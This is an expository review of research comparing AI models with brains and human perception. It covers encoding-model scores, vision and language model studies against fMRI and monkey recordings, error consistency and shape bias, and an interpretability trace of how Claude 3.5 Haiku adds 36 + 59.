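A real layer has so many units that the weights could fit accidents in the recordings. Many researchers therefore penalise large weights. If $X$ is a table of the network's activity with one row per image, and $Y$ is the same kind of table for the brain, they choose the weights $W$ that minimise

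$$\|Y - XW\|^2 + \lambda\,\|W\|^2.$$

The first term is the prediction error, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models* (Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues, 2025) uses this form. The main protection, though, is to test the weights on images not used in the fitting. Gokce and Schrimpf predict the activity for the remaining 10% of the images and calculate the correlation between prediction and recording, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. They do this ten times and normalise the result.

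Normalising is necessary because neurons do not respond in exactly the same way each time an animal sees an image. The *noise ceiling* is the best score any model could get on such data. If half the variation in a recording is noise, even a perfect model will reach a correlation of only $\sqrt{0.5} \approx 0.71$. In that recording, a model with a correlation of 0.5 accounts for 25% of the variation, which is half of what a perfect model would account for.

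Researchers can estimate the ceiling by showing the same images repeatedly. *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (Merlin and Toneva, 2026) estimates it by predicting one person's brain activity from another's. Differences between people lower this second estimate, so a model can come close to it and still fail to predict much of the activity in any one brain.

### What a good score leaves open

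The late and early adders described earlier show that a network can predict brain activity perfectly without working the same way as the brain. Suppose a tiny brain works like the late adder and holds (3, 4), while a network works like the early adder and holds (7, 4). Subtracting 4 from 7 gives 3, so a linear map predicts the brain's activity perfectly, although the two add at different points. A network that held (3, 4) and then subtracted instead of adding would also predict it perfectly.

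The fitting also doesn't penalize a network for features the brain doesn't use. If half the network's units respond to watermarks and the brain ignores watermarks, the fit can give those units zero weight without lowering the score. The test images may also fail to separate two features that usually occur together. A network that detects grass could predict the activity of brain cells that respond to cows if most of the cows in the photographs stand on grass.

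A high score means that a linear map can predict the brain's activity from the network's. The score measures similarity in representation, so the brain and the network could still use different procedures before and after the recorded stage.

A low score does not prove a difference, because the researchers may have chosen the wrong kind of map.

### Using other animals to choose the map

The strictest possible map would pair each unit with one neuron, but even people's brains don't match one another neuron by neuron, since the number of neurons in the human neocortex can differ by a factor of two from person to person. A very flexible map, such as a large network trained to convert one set of activity into another, can make almost anything look similar. Linear maps fall in between, and researchers have mostly used them without a strong reason to think they are right.

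Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2025), in *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms*, suggest a reason for choosing one map over another. They ask what kind of map is needed to predict one animal's brain activity from another's, then use the same kind for models. They define the *inter-animal transform class* as the smallest set of functions that maps activity between members of a population as accurately as possible. A model passes their test if researchers could mistake it for another member of the population.

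Searching through every set of functions is not feasible, so Thobani and colleagues compared several familiar methods. A good one should find that the same brain area is similar in different animals and that different areas are not. For one area in one animal, let $a$ be its average dissimilarity to the same area in the others, and $b$ its average dissimilarity to other areas. The score is

$$s = \frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}.$$

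Suppose a very strict method finds little similarity anywhere, with $a = 0.7$ and $b = 0.8$. Its score is about 0.13. A very flexible method that finds similarity everywhere, with $a = 0.10$ and $b = 0.15$, scores 0.33. A method in between, with $a = 0.2$ and $b = 0.6$, scores 0.67. A map so strict that it does not match the same area in two animals is not much use for telling mechanisms apart, although many researchers had assumed that stricter maps are always better at this.

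Thobani and colleagues first tested the methods on a population of artificial "animals", image networks that differed only in their random starting weights and the order of their training data. Even between networks this similar, a linear map predicted the outputs of units in the middle layers only moderately well, because each unit applies a nonlinear rule to the weighted sum of its inputs. The sums were close to linearly related at every layer. Thobani and colleagues call this the zippering effect, and to allow for it they built a map that undoes the nonlinear rule, applies a linear formula and then reapplies the rule. This map predicted much better than the plain linear map, and a flexible seven-layer network trained on a million response patterns did not do substantially better than the new map.

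An approximate version of this map again beat the linear one in recordings from 31 mice, but not in human brain scans, perhaps because each point in a scan pools the activity of many neurons. The linear map may therefore be about right for such scans, but it probably understates how similar two systems are when the recordings come from single neurons.

Thobani and colleagues test models in both directions, predicting brain activity from the model and the model's activity from the brain, because if two animals are alike, each one's activity predicts the other's. They applied this to a family of image networks whose training encourages a brain-like spatial arrangement of the units. In the usual direction, predicting human brain activity from the models, these networks and their rivals scored about the same. In the reverse direction, the scores differed clearly, and networks with a moderate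 spatial constraint, which other evidence had also favoured, did better. Units that respond to things the brain ignores lower a model's score only in the reverse direction, because brain activity cannot predict them.

The reverse test can fail because recordings sample only some of the neurons and may miss the relevant ones. To show a shared procedure, a model would have to pass in both directions at each stage in turn, not just at one. The studies of vision and language below mostly use weaker comparisons.

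### Better vision, more brain-like activity

In 2014 Daniel Yamins and colleagues found that units in a network trained to recognise objects responded to images much as neurons in monkeys' inferior temporal (IT) cortex do. Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025) recount in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* that this network, trained only to classify objects, matched the neurons' responses better than one trained directly to predict them. Over the following years, networks that recognised objects more accurately also tended to predict IT responses better. It seemed that engineers' improvements in image recognition would by themselves give neuroscientists better models of the brain.

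*Alignment between Brains and AI* (Shen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), the largest recent study in favour of this idea, compared 630 models (594 vision and 36 language) with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) scans of four people looking at thousands of photographs. fMRI measures changes in blood oxygen, an indirect sign of neural activity, in small blocks of tissue called voxels. The study used a version of CKA, which compares overall patterns of similarity, rather than fitting an encoding model. It then averaged each model's scores over the 5% of brain regions that matched that model best.

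Models that performed better had representations more similar to the brain's. The correlation between performance and similarity was 0.53 for vision models and 0.89 for language models, which means the two shared 28% of their variation for vision and 79% for language (the squares of the correlations).

The second figure is less impressive than it looks. The people in the scanner saw photographs, while the language models read captions for the same photographs. *Alignment between Brains and AI*, in its version for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), acknowledges that the result for language models therefore concerns the meaning of what people see. It doesn't show that the models process language as people do. The study also included only 36 language models, ranging from half a billion to 72 billion weights. Larger language models tend to perform better, so the correlation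 cannot separate the effect of performance from that of size.

Shen and colleagues also followed some models through training. In the vision models, brain similarity reached about 85% of its maximum within the first fifth of training, well before accuracy did. The researchers first suggested that brain-like representations might be a necessary step towards high performance. In the 2026 version, they more cautiously describe these representations as an early correlate of learning. Another possibility is that networks quickly learn generally useful features that brains also have, and that most of their later improvement depends on something else.

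Ready-made models differ in many ways at once, so correlations across them leave the causes unclear. Raugel and colleagues trained eight versions of DINOv3, a vision model that learns from unlabelled images, and varied its size, the amount of training and the type of image. They compared these versions with fMRI scans of eight people and magnetoencephalography (MEG) recordings of four others. MEG measures the brain's magnetic field many times a second.

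Training greatly increased the correlation between predicted and recorded activity, from 0.03 to 0.09 averaged over all voxels. For the best voxel, it reached 0.45. The average reached half its final value after about 2% of the training. The network's size had a smaller effect. A version with 21 million weights scored 0.096, and one about fifty times larger, with 1.1 billion, scored 0.107, about 11% higher.

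To test the effect of image type, researchers trained three copies of the same network on ten million images each: one on ordinary photographs, one on satellite images, and one on microscope images of cells. All three copies became more brain-like, but the one trained on ordinary photographs ended up closest to the brain, even in the earliest visual areas. This fits the Umwelt hypothesis, which predicts that systems with more similar experience form more similar representations.

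The order of processing matched too. Early layers best predicted early visual areas and the earliest responses to an image, while later layers best predicted later responses and more distant regions, including parts of the prefrontal cortex. A match across a sequence of stages is better evidence of a shared mechanism than a single score, but it is still coarse. Two quite different procedures could both go from simple features to complex ones, and Raugel and colleagues point out that the DINOv3 models are hierarchical by design.

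### Where the trend stops

Linsley and colleagues compared networks of increasing accuracy on the same IT recordings that Yamins and colleagues had used. The networks' predictions of the neurons' responses improved with accuracy until the networks labelled about 70% of ImageNet's photographs correctly, when the best ones explained roughly half the variation in the responses. Among more accurate networks, the predictions got worse.

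They checked this using a large public library of vision models and other recordings, made while monkeys looked at different parts of natural images. They took human accuracy on ImageNet from an earlier experiment in which five people spent a year labelling most of its test images. By that standard, 111 of the models reached human accuracy and four exceeded it. But similarity to IT fell among the most accurate models. EVA-02, a superhuman model from 2023, predicted the neurons' responses no better than a small network from 2019.

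Among the less accurate models, higher accuracy and more training data were associated with better predictions of brain activity. Linsley and colleagues found no property, including size, design and type of data, that explained which of the more accurate models predicted brain activity better.

Their third comparison bears more directly on mechanism. They made an online game, ClickMe, in which players teach a network to recognise an object by highlighting the parts of a picture that identify it. The game produced maps of the regions that people consider important, and different players' maps agreed well. For the networks, the researchers calculated how much a slight change to each pixel would change the decision. Backpropagation can calculate this as easily as it calculates slopes for the weights.

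A network trained to withstand small malicious changes to its input matched the human maps best, capturing about half of their variation. The match dropped steeply in more accurate networks. Some of them relied on backgrounds, textures or watermarks, which people treat as irrelevant. A network that recognises a fish partly by the hands holding it may label as many photographs correctly as a person does, but it will respond differently if someone removes the hands.

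The networks' maps measure the effect of changing the input, whereas the human maps record what people highlighted, and people do not always know which details they rely on. Their choices seem to be a fair guide here, because the highlighted regions were more useful for recognising the objects than regions that merely catch the eye.

Linsley and colleagues then trained networks to classify images and match the human maps at the same time. The networks came to use parts of a picture more like the ones people use, and they also predicted IT responses better. So networks of this kind can learn a more human-like way of recognising objects, but ordinary training for accuracy doesn't lead them to it, as one would expect if more than one mechanism can do the task.

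Public models are trained in many different ways. To get a cleaner comparison, Gokce and Schrimpf trained over 600 models themselves, varying design, size and data in a controlled way. They measured how well each model predicted activity in four areas of the monkey visual pathway, from V1, the first visual area of the cortex, to IT. They also measured behavioural similarity, which is how closely a model's pattern of confusions between objects resembled that of primates.

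Let $C$ be the number of calculations used in training, in units of $10^{13}$. The curves that best fit the results are

$$\text{neural similarity} = 0.48 - 0.55\,C^{-0.16}, \qquad \text{behavioural similarity} = 1 - 1.4\,C^{-0.06}.$$

| Calculations in training | Neural similarity | Behavioural similarity |
|---|---|---|
| $10^{17}$ | 0.35 | 0.19 |
| $10^{19}$ | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| $10^{21}$ | 0.45 | 0.54 |

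With more computing, the models' behaviour keeps getting closer to that of primates, but their neural similarity levels off at 0.48 of the possible score. Gokce and Schrimpf warn that these trends may not hold beyond the scales they tested. Models trained without labels reached the same plateau, as did models with very different designs. Convolutional networks, whose wiring is partly based on the visual cortex, started out far ahead, and some scored high before any training. That part of the similarity cannot come from learning the task, so it is not evidence that the task forces a particular solution.

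We would expect this split between behaviour and brain activity if models can match an ability by different means. But Gokce and Schrimpf used a one-way linear map, and Thobani and colleagues found that such a map makes even networks of identical design match imperfectly, so 0.48 does not measure how much mechanism models and brains share. A better map would probably raise the plateau, but there is less reason to think it would make neural similarity start rising again along with behaviour.

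### Why the vision studies disagree

| Study | Vision models | Brain data | Measure | As models improve or grow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues | 594 public models | fMRI, four people | CKA, best-matching regions | Similarity rises |
| Raugel and colleagues | Eight versions of DINOv3 | fMRI, eight people; MEG, four people | Encoding model | Similarity rises, with small gains from size |
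| Linsley and colleagues | Hundreds of public models | Neurons in monkey IT | Encoding model | Similarity rises, then falls |
| Gokce and Schrimpf | Over 600 models trained for the study | Neurons in four monkey visual areas | Encoding model | Similarity rises, then levels off |

The choice of models explains some of this disagreement. Gokce and Schrimpf, who found a plateau where Linsley and colleagues found a decline, used models trained mostly on two standard image collections, whereas many of the public models Linsley and colleagues used had also been trained on huge collections from the internet. But the choice of models cannot explain the sharpest conflict, because Shen and colleagues took their vision models from the same public library as Linsley and colleagues. Most of the vision models Shen and colleagues used were also above 70% accuracy on ImageNet, where similarity should already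 have been falling.

The measures differ more. Linsley and colleagues drew their trend through the models that best predicted the brain at each level of accuracy, while Shen and colleagues calculated a correlation across all the models. An encoding model can give a unit any weight that improves its predictions, but CKA uses the network's activity without reweighting it. Shen and colleagues reported that their rankings were consistent across many settings and alternatives. Different settings of CKA did mostly agree, but for one of their two groups of models, the ranking by one version of CKA had a correlation of only 0.02 with a ranking by shared near neighbours, so which models count as "more brain-like" can depend on the measure.

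Differences in the brain data probably matter too. Each fMRI voxel combines signals from many neurons, so fMRI can show that two systems organise images in broadly the same way but miss differences between individual cells. The human studies also covered the whole cortex, while the monkey studies covered only the visual pathway. Raugel and colleagues found that greater model size mainly improved predictions of activity in regions at the front of the brain. In the first visual areas, it helped only among the smallest models. That looks a lot like the plateau in the monkey data, and the gains in Raugel and colleagues' average score were shrinking too.

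On this reading, the results conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. Learning visual tasks makes networks more brain-like, but most of the gain comes early, and further gains in accuracy do not reliably make them more similar to neurons in the visual pathway. Testing this would require applying both measures to the same set of models, using both kinds of recording.

The plateau appears to conflict with the contravariance principle, which says that harder tasks leave fewer and more similar solutions. Its defenders can reasonably reply that going from 80% to 90% on ImageNet may depend on learning which backgrounds and watermarks go with which label, something monkeys never had to do. In that case, the networks are doing a slightly different task from the animal's rather than a harder version of it, and the principle does not apply. But this reply greatly limits the principle's scope,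 because most of what engineers train networks to do differs from what evolution selected for in at least this way.

### One story in three languages

Language models reliably predict brain responses to language, but there is less evidence that they share a procedure with the brain. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts*, used fMRI scans of 112 people who listened to *The Little Prince* for about an hour and a half in English, Mandarin or French. They fitted encoding models on eight of the nine parts of the recording and tested them on the ninth. Blood flow changes slowly, so scans taken seconds apart resemble each other whatever the person hears, and holding out a whole part avoids mistaking that resemblance for successful prediction.

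The main model was a multilingual version of BERT, an early transformer. It predicted activity in many of the same regions in all three languages, including the usual language areas and some structures deep in the brain. The correlations were small, peaking at 0.038 when averaged over large networks of regions, but the pattern was consistent across people and languages.

Yang and colleagues then tested several explanations of why the model predicts the brain. A popular one is that a transformer's layers correspond to stages of understanding, from sounds and words up to the meaning of a story. If so, the layer that best predicts a region should get later from the hearing areas to regions that combine information over longer periods. They found no such progression. Regions did have best layers, but these followed no common order across the three languages. Prediction scores hardly changed from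 layer to layer, even though the model's representations changed considerably.

Another explanation is that transformers, like people, use the surrounding words to interpret each word. To test this, the researchers used FastText, an older method that gives each word one fixed list of numbers, so "bank" gets the same list in a story about a river as in one about a loan. FastText predicted brain activity as well as BERT did, or slightly better.

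FastText has no procedure for understanding a sentence. It represents "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" with the same lists of numbers in a different order. If it predicts brain recordings as well as a transformer does, then most of the transformer's score in this experiment can come from the meanings of individual words, and the score is not evidence that people and transformers put sentences together in the same way.

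Context did improve the predictions somewhat. FastText and BERT differ in more than their use of context, so Yang and colleagues also compared BERT's last layer with BERT's input, where each word still has a fixed list of numbers. The last layer predicted the recordings better, and it added information beyond the input in 46 of the 416 regions. But these regions were not concentrated in the areas that other research associates with context.

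Two more candidates failed to match the rise and fall of the brain scores from layer to layer. One was *surprisal*, a measure of how unexpected a word is, which should matter if brains and models are alike because both predict what comes next. The other was the number of dimensions that a layer effectively uses, which shows how much it has compressed its information.

This is evidence against some accounts of shared computation, but it doesn't rule out others. BERT saw only one sentence at a time, about 15 words on average, so it had little chance to benefit from context. The story was also simple, and fMRI is too slow to follow the processing of single words. Earlier studies, some using faster recording methods, did find that later layers match later stages of processing. Yang and colleagues also tried two other transformers. GPT-2 behaved much like BERT, but the layers of Mistral, a larger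 model, differed more from one another in a few places.

### Training a model to be less like a brain

All these comparisons are observational. Merlin and Toneva instead intervened by making language models less similar to the brain and measuring what else changed. They used small versions of BERT, GPT-2 and Llama, and fMRI recordings of people reading a chapter of *Harry Potter* or transcripts of spoken stories.

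Merlin and Toneva attached two outputs to each model. One continued to predict words, as in ordinary training, and the other learned to predict the reader's brain activity from the model's representations. Normally, backpropagation would also adjust the model to make this second prediction easier. They reversed the sign of that correction, so the model learned representations that made brain activity harder to predict, even as the second output was trained to predict it. As a control, they trained other copies the same way but shuffled the order of the scans, so that the brain activity no longer corresponded to the text.

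In most cases, the altered models predicted brain activity much less well than the controls, especially in language areas, but did not differ significantly in how well they predicted words. This is modest evidence for underdetermination, because two models did about equally well on the same text at the task they were trained for, while their representations differed in how brain-like they were.

The altered models did not match the controls at everything, however. Merlin and Toneva tested the models on more than 200 sets of language problems, such as identifying a noun or noticing that "the cucumber were hurled" is ungrammatical. The altered models scored below the controls more often than above them, and the gap was clearest for grammar and meaning. It was significant for BERT and Llama. For GPT-2 it fell just short of significance with the *Harry Potter* data, and with the other stories,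 where the training had removed less of the brain similarity, the results were inconsistent. Models trained to be *more* brain-like did better than the controls in every setting, but not always better than the original models, which had received no extra training.

Merlin and Toneva's experiment supports a weaker claim than their conclusion that a model needs brain similarity to keep its command of language. They tested each model by training a small classifier on its representations, which measured what information the representations contained. Brain activity during reading depends on the text's meaning and grammar, so training a model's representations to predict that activity less well will tend to remove information about both. The classifiers will then do worse, whether or not the model and the brain ever processed this information in the same way.

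The shuffled control cannot rule out that the models did worse because they lost information about language, since training on shuffled scans removes no particular kind of information. A stricter control would remove the same amount of language information without affecting the brain predictions. If models under that control did just as badly on the tests, the loss of language information would explain the damage, and brain similarity would have had no special role.

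## What mistakes reveal that accuracy hides

A system's answers, especially its wrong ones, are also evidence about how it works. Two systems that each label 80 out of 100 photographs correctly have the same accuracy, but they may fail on the same 20 photographs or on 20 different ones. If a person and a network with the same accuracy fail on different photographs, their abilities differ in a way their scores don't show, and they may be recognising objects by different means. But the difference can have a more ordinary explanation, such as one of them having had a worse view.

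### Performance and competence

Linguists and psychologists distinguish *competence*, the internal knowledge and rules behind an ability, from *performance*, what someone does on a particular occasion. A native English speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" knows the past tense of "swim" and has merely slipped. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) argues that researchers neglect this distinction when they compare people with machines.

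Psychologists who study infants and animals have long had to work out whether a failure comes from a lack of knowledge or from a physical limit. Babies know something about gravity, because when they watch a puppet show, they stare longer at an object that floats in mid-air than at one resting on a surface. They probably drop their toys because they can't control their hands well. Allowing for such limits can also confirm a difference in ability. Researchers taught a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky sign language, in case only his vocal tract kept him from talking. He learned some words but never the grammar.

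A fair comparison sometimes requires giving the machine human limits. Changes to a photograph that are too faint for people to see can make a network call a cat a dog. People may be unaffected because of the limits of their eyes and screens, rather than because their brains process what they see in a profoundly different way. Elsayed and colleagues put a model of the retina in front of several networks and searched for changes that still fooled them. These changes gave the cat dog-like features, and people who glimpsed the picture called it a dog too.

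In other cases, a fair comparison requires putting people under the machine's limits. Networks confidently label some meaningless-looking patterns as familiar objects, but they have to pick from a fixed list and can't answer "black and white bars". When Zhou and Firestone had people choose from such a list, the people picked the network's label more often than chance would predict.

In 2020, Firestone gave an example of a difference that survived such checks. When judging whether two shapes were the same, nine convolutional networks performed at or near chance. On one such problem, people needed six examples, while the best network was still not clearly above chance after a million. Some researchers thought these tasks required feedback connections, which the networks lacked, but Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021) reported in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans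 and machines* that feedback might not be necessary. A real difference between people and some networks may therefore not apply to other networks.

Comparisons can also be unfair because they measure the machine against an idealized human. Cameron Buckner calls this bias "anthropofabulation", and *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* argues that critics examine the machine's performance closely but hardly question the human standard. The remedy is to test real people on the same items and count their mistakes too.

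### Error consistency

*Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) introduced *error consistency*, which measures how much more often two systems fail on the same items than would be expected from their accuracies alone. It uses only whether each system was right or wrong on each item.

Suppose a person and a network each label 80% of the images correctly. If their errors are unrelated, both will be right on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the images and both wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, so they will agree on 68% by chance. Now suppose they actually agree on 80%. Error consistency is Cohen's kappa, a statistic that divides the agreement beyond chance by the most there could be:

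$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}} = \frac{0.80 - 0.68}{1 - 0.68} = 0.375.$$

Suppose two classifiers each make 20 errors on the same 100 images and share 10 of them, where we would expect 4 by chance. Kappa would be 1 if they shared all 20 errors, 0 if they shared 4, and negative if they shared fewer than 4.

*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meyen and colleagues, 2025) gives kappa a more intuitive meaning. When two systems are equally accurate, kappa is the share of responses that one would have to copy from the other, while giving the rest independently, to produce the observed agreement. In the example, that share is 37.5%.

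Two systems can have a high kappa and still use different procedures, just as they can get the same sum by different methods. Geirhos and colleagues treat similar errors as necessary, but not sufficient, for similar strategies. Even that is slightly too strong, because two people using the same strategy can lose concentration on different images and so make different errors. The useful comparison is therefore between a network's consistency with people and people's consistency with one another.

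In a 2020 study that used pictures combining the shape of one object with the texture of another, people's error consistency with one another averaged 0.33. CORnet-S, a network with a brain-inspired design and a record score on a benchmark of brain similarity, had an error consistency of only 0.07 with people, but 0.71 with an ordinary image network.

Kappa becomes misleading when accuracies differ. Suppose the person is still right 80% of the time but the network is right 95% of the time. Even if the person got every item wrong that the network did, kappa would be only 0.35. A network that never makes an error always gets 0. A low score can therefore mean that the machine is better at the task, without showing much about how it works.

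The measure is also noisy. Klein and colleagues calculated that even with 400 images, the 95% confidence interval is about 0.2 wide, roughly the size of the gap between people and machines in a well-known 2021 comparison. When they re-analysed that comparison, the gap held up, but many of the differences between models did not.

### Shape, texture and blur

If a picture shows a cat with the skin of an elephant, people call it a cat, while many convolutional networks call it an elephant. *Shape bias* measures this preference as the share of answers that match the shape, out of all answers that match either the shape or the texture. If a model gives the shape's label for 300 of 1,200 pictures, the texture's label for 200 and neither for the other 700, its shape bias is 300/500 = 0.6. People score about 0.96. The 700 other answers don't count, so a model can have a high shape bias and still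 be bad at the task.

For years, researchers cited the networks' low shape bias as evidence that they recognise objects by texture. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) points out flaws in the original test. The texture covered the background as well as the object, which gave texture an advantage when networks were tested. People answered by clicking on icons of object outlines, which may have nudged them towards shape.

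Burgert and colleagues removed one kind of information at a time from pictures and measured how much accuracy remained. An older type of convolutional network with basic training kept 80% of its accuracy when they smoothed away texture. When they cut each picture into a six-by-six grid and shuffled the squares, which destroys the shapes of an object's parts, the network kept only 28%, while people kept 76%. The network therefore differed from people mainly in its dependence on small-scale shape. With a modern training procedure, the same design kept 62% of its accuracy on the shuffled pictures, so much of the difference came from how engineers had trained the network.

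Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, found an even simpler source of differences. They blurred the test images they gave to OpenCLIP, a large model trained on captioned pictures, without changing the model's weights.

| | Error consistency with people | Shape bias | Accuracy on altered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.43 | 0.96 | 0.72 |
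| OpenCLIP, unblurred images | 0.28 | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| OpenCLIP, blurred images | 0.37 | 0.96 | 0.72 |

Blurring removed the whole gap in shape bias and more than half the gap in error consistency. This is probably because the people in these experiments saw each image for only a fifth of a second, during which the eye and the first stages of visual processing pass on little fine detail. When Wolff and colleagues filtered the images according to measured human sensitivity at that viewing time, error consistency rose to almost the same level, 0.365.

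Researchers making earlier comparisons had therefore mistaken a difference in input for a difference in processing. Some had also wrongly suggested that Imagen, which generates pictures from text, seemed especially human because it had learned to generate images. Imagen had an error consistency of 0.31 and a shape bias of 0.99. But it also shrinks its input to 64 by 64 pixels, and shrinking OpenCLIP's images in the same way raised OpenCLIP's error consistency to 0.35.

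The result doesn't show that people and OpenCLIP recognise objects in the same way once they have the same input, because blurring also lowered the model's accuracy to the human level, which by itself makes a higher kappa possible. A network given sharp images also uses details that people miss at a glance. Wolff and colleagues think this trade-off is fundamental, since a machine that is more accurate than people has to use features that people don't. That would fit Linsley and colleagues' finding that the most accurate networks predict monkeys' neurons less well.

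Training also matters. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues, 2026) kept the network's design and data fixed and varied only the balance between learning to label images and learning what images look like. On each of six tests, including error consistency and shape bias, the most human-like network was one trained on a mixture of the two.

### Errors on harder images

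An average over easy and hard images can hide further differences. In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) compared 31 models with people on images altered in 14 ways, such as by adding noise or reducing contrast. Noise and blur have no natural common scale, so they grouped the images by how far human accuracy fell. They left out the hardest group because when people are guessing, their errors have no pattern for a model to match.

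On moderately hard images, convolutional networks made more human-like errors than vision transformers. On very hard images, vision transformers made the more human-like errors, and with heavy blur or noise the convolutional networks' error consistency with people was close to zero. Models trained on both images and text matched human errors well at both levels of difficulty, but no model matched people's errors as closely as people matched one another's.

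Xu and colleagues also checked whether people and models that mislabeled the same image gave it the same wrong label. On moderately hard images, several models agreed with people almost as much as people agreed with each other. Some alterations evidently make an object look like a particular other thing to both people and networks.

This limits what we can infer from shared errors. Shape and texture usually go together in a mildly altered photograph, so a system that relies on shape can fail on many of the same images as one that relies on texture. The difference may appear only when an alteration destroys one cue and spares the other. The study also has the problem that Wolff and colleagues identified, because it uses human answers from the same brief-exposure experiments without adjusting the models' input to match. Part of the remaining gap therefore probably comes from the limits of human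 sight.

### Images made to split the models

Researchers can also search for disagreement directly. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) did this in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* with four *robust* classifiers, networks trained to resist tiny malicious changes to an image. Other research had found that such training makes networks more like human and animal vision in some respects, so these classifiers were good candidates for seeing as people do.

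The search worked on two classifiers at a time and gave each a different target, such as "lion" for one and "race car" for the other. A program adjusted 130 numbers that controlled an image generator, kept the changes that made each classifier more confident of its target, and repeated this for up to 500 rounds. This produced a picture that one classifier labelled a lion and the other a race car. Six pairs of classifiers, 56 ordered pairs of categories and three images for each combination gave 1,008 "controversial" images.

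Sixty people each judged 168 of the images, choosing between the two target categories with no time limit, so every image received ten judgments. Each of the four classifiers predicted people's individual choices with an accuracy of 48.6–51.3% on the images designed to make it disagree with another classifier. Guessing would give 50%. The majority judgment of the other participants predicted the same choices with an accuracy of 85.0–86.8%. The classifiers did no better than chance even on images where all ten people agreed.

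The design guaranteed part of this result. The two classifiers in a pair always disagreed, so siding with one meant siding against the other, and the four classifiers had to average about 50%. But people did not have to split evenly between them. Reznik and colleagues simulated choices that followed one classifier's predictions, apart from a realistic amount of variation, and that classifier reached 85.5–87.9%. In the real experiment, no classifier stood out, so none of the four separates these categories where people do.

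The search looked for each classifier's weak spots, so a classifier's failures on these images do not show how often it would disagree with people about ordinary photographs. The same four classifiers agreed with people 64.6–72.0% of the time on images designed to make two other classifiers disagree, so much of the failure was specific to the classifier the search had targeted. The neuroscientist Nikolaus Kriegeskorte has suggested that individual people might have their own weak spots too. These would be very hard to find, since a single search could try 11,000 pictures, more than any volunteer would sit through.

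A fairer comparison uses 17 other robust classifiers that were not used to make the images. They agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time on average, whereas participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. The more robust classifiers did not agree with participants more often. The images may still have been unusually hard for these 17, because they were designed to make similar networks disagree.

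Human eyesight is a less likely explanation here than in the blurring study, because people could look for as long as they liked. The result is good evidence that people and these classifiers use different criteria for the same categories. It is less clear whether they also follow different procedures, since two people can both judge trees by height and still disagree about where "shrub" ends and "tree" begins. The 17 classifiers also agreed with one another only 67.2% of the time, so on these images they differed as much from each other as from people.

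### Strange intelligence and human variety

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) call an intelligence "familiar" to the degree that it resembles ours and "strange" to the degree that it doesn't. It can be outwardly familiar, by acting as people do, or inwardly familiar, by using the same mechanisms. They expect AI to be strange, combining superhuman abilities with mistakes few people would make, such as taking a strawberry for a toy poodle.

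They also reject the idea of ranking minds on a single scale. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in various environments, and there is no neutral way to decide how much each goal and environment should count. So one absurd mistake doesn't show that a system lacks general intelligence, nor does a high IQ score show that it has broad abilities. For the same reason, the claim that people and machines have similar abilities has to be checked task by task.

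Chilson and Schwitzgebel predict a strange profile of abilities largely because AI systems have a different architecture and history from people. That reasoning is close to the argument's fourth premise, that different starting points, materials and searches will probably lead to different mechanisms, so the prediction can't independently support that premise. A strange profile can also come from an ordinary procedure. A person who could hold a thousand numbers in mind at once would have a very odd pattern of abilities, even if they did arithmetic in the usual way.

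People make bizarre mistakes too, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel themselves point out that nobody takes optical illusions as proof that people lack general intelligence. This comparison is a good defence of machine intelligence, but it does little to show that machines work as people do. Most people fall for the same illusions, as we would expect if their visual systems work in similar ways. Networks, according to research that Firestone cites, fall for some human illusions but not others.

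People also disagree with one another. In 2015 a photograph of a dress looked black and blue to some people and white and gold to others, and as Firestone points out, such disagreements don't imply radically different brains. So a single disagreement between a person and a network proves little. A better test is whether networks differ from people more than people differ from each other. In the experiment with controversial images they did, by 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 11.9 to 16.0). With blurred images, OpenCLIP came much closer to the human range, at 0.37 against 0.43.

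## How language models add and count

Brain recordings and patterns of error give only indirect evidence of how a person or model does a task. For a few simple tasks, researchers have traced the steps inside a language model and changed some of them to see how the answer changes. They can compare those steps with a person's, and the results differ for addition, tracking the length of a line and finding a rhyme.

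### Tracing 36 + 59

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, released in October 2024. They trained a second network to imitate the model's internal activity using 30 million *features*. Each feature is inactive on most inputs, and many have a meaning people can name, such as "a number ending in 9". For a given input, the researchers drew a graph showing which features activated others. The graph describes the second network, so it is only a hypothesis about the original model. They tested it by suppressing or adding features in the original.

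The method gave Lindsey and colleagues satisfying insight for about a quarter of the inputs they tried. They published only successes, and even those capture only a small fraction of the mechanisms at work. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), people need a few hours to understand the method's graph for an input of only tens of words. The published cases may also look more human than the model as a whole, because a mechanism is easiest to follow when people can name its parts.

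One sum the model got right was 36 + 59. It computes the rough size of the answer and its last digit in parallel, on separate paths. On the path for size, a feature for adding roughly 36 to roughly 60 activates another for a sum near 92. On the path for the last digit, a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9 activates another for a sum ending in 5.

Each path then raises the scores of the answers that fit it. Any ten consecutive whole numbers include exactly one that ends in 5, so if the estimate narrows the answer to 88 through 97, only 95 fits both the estimate and the last digit.

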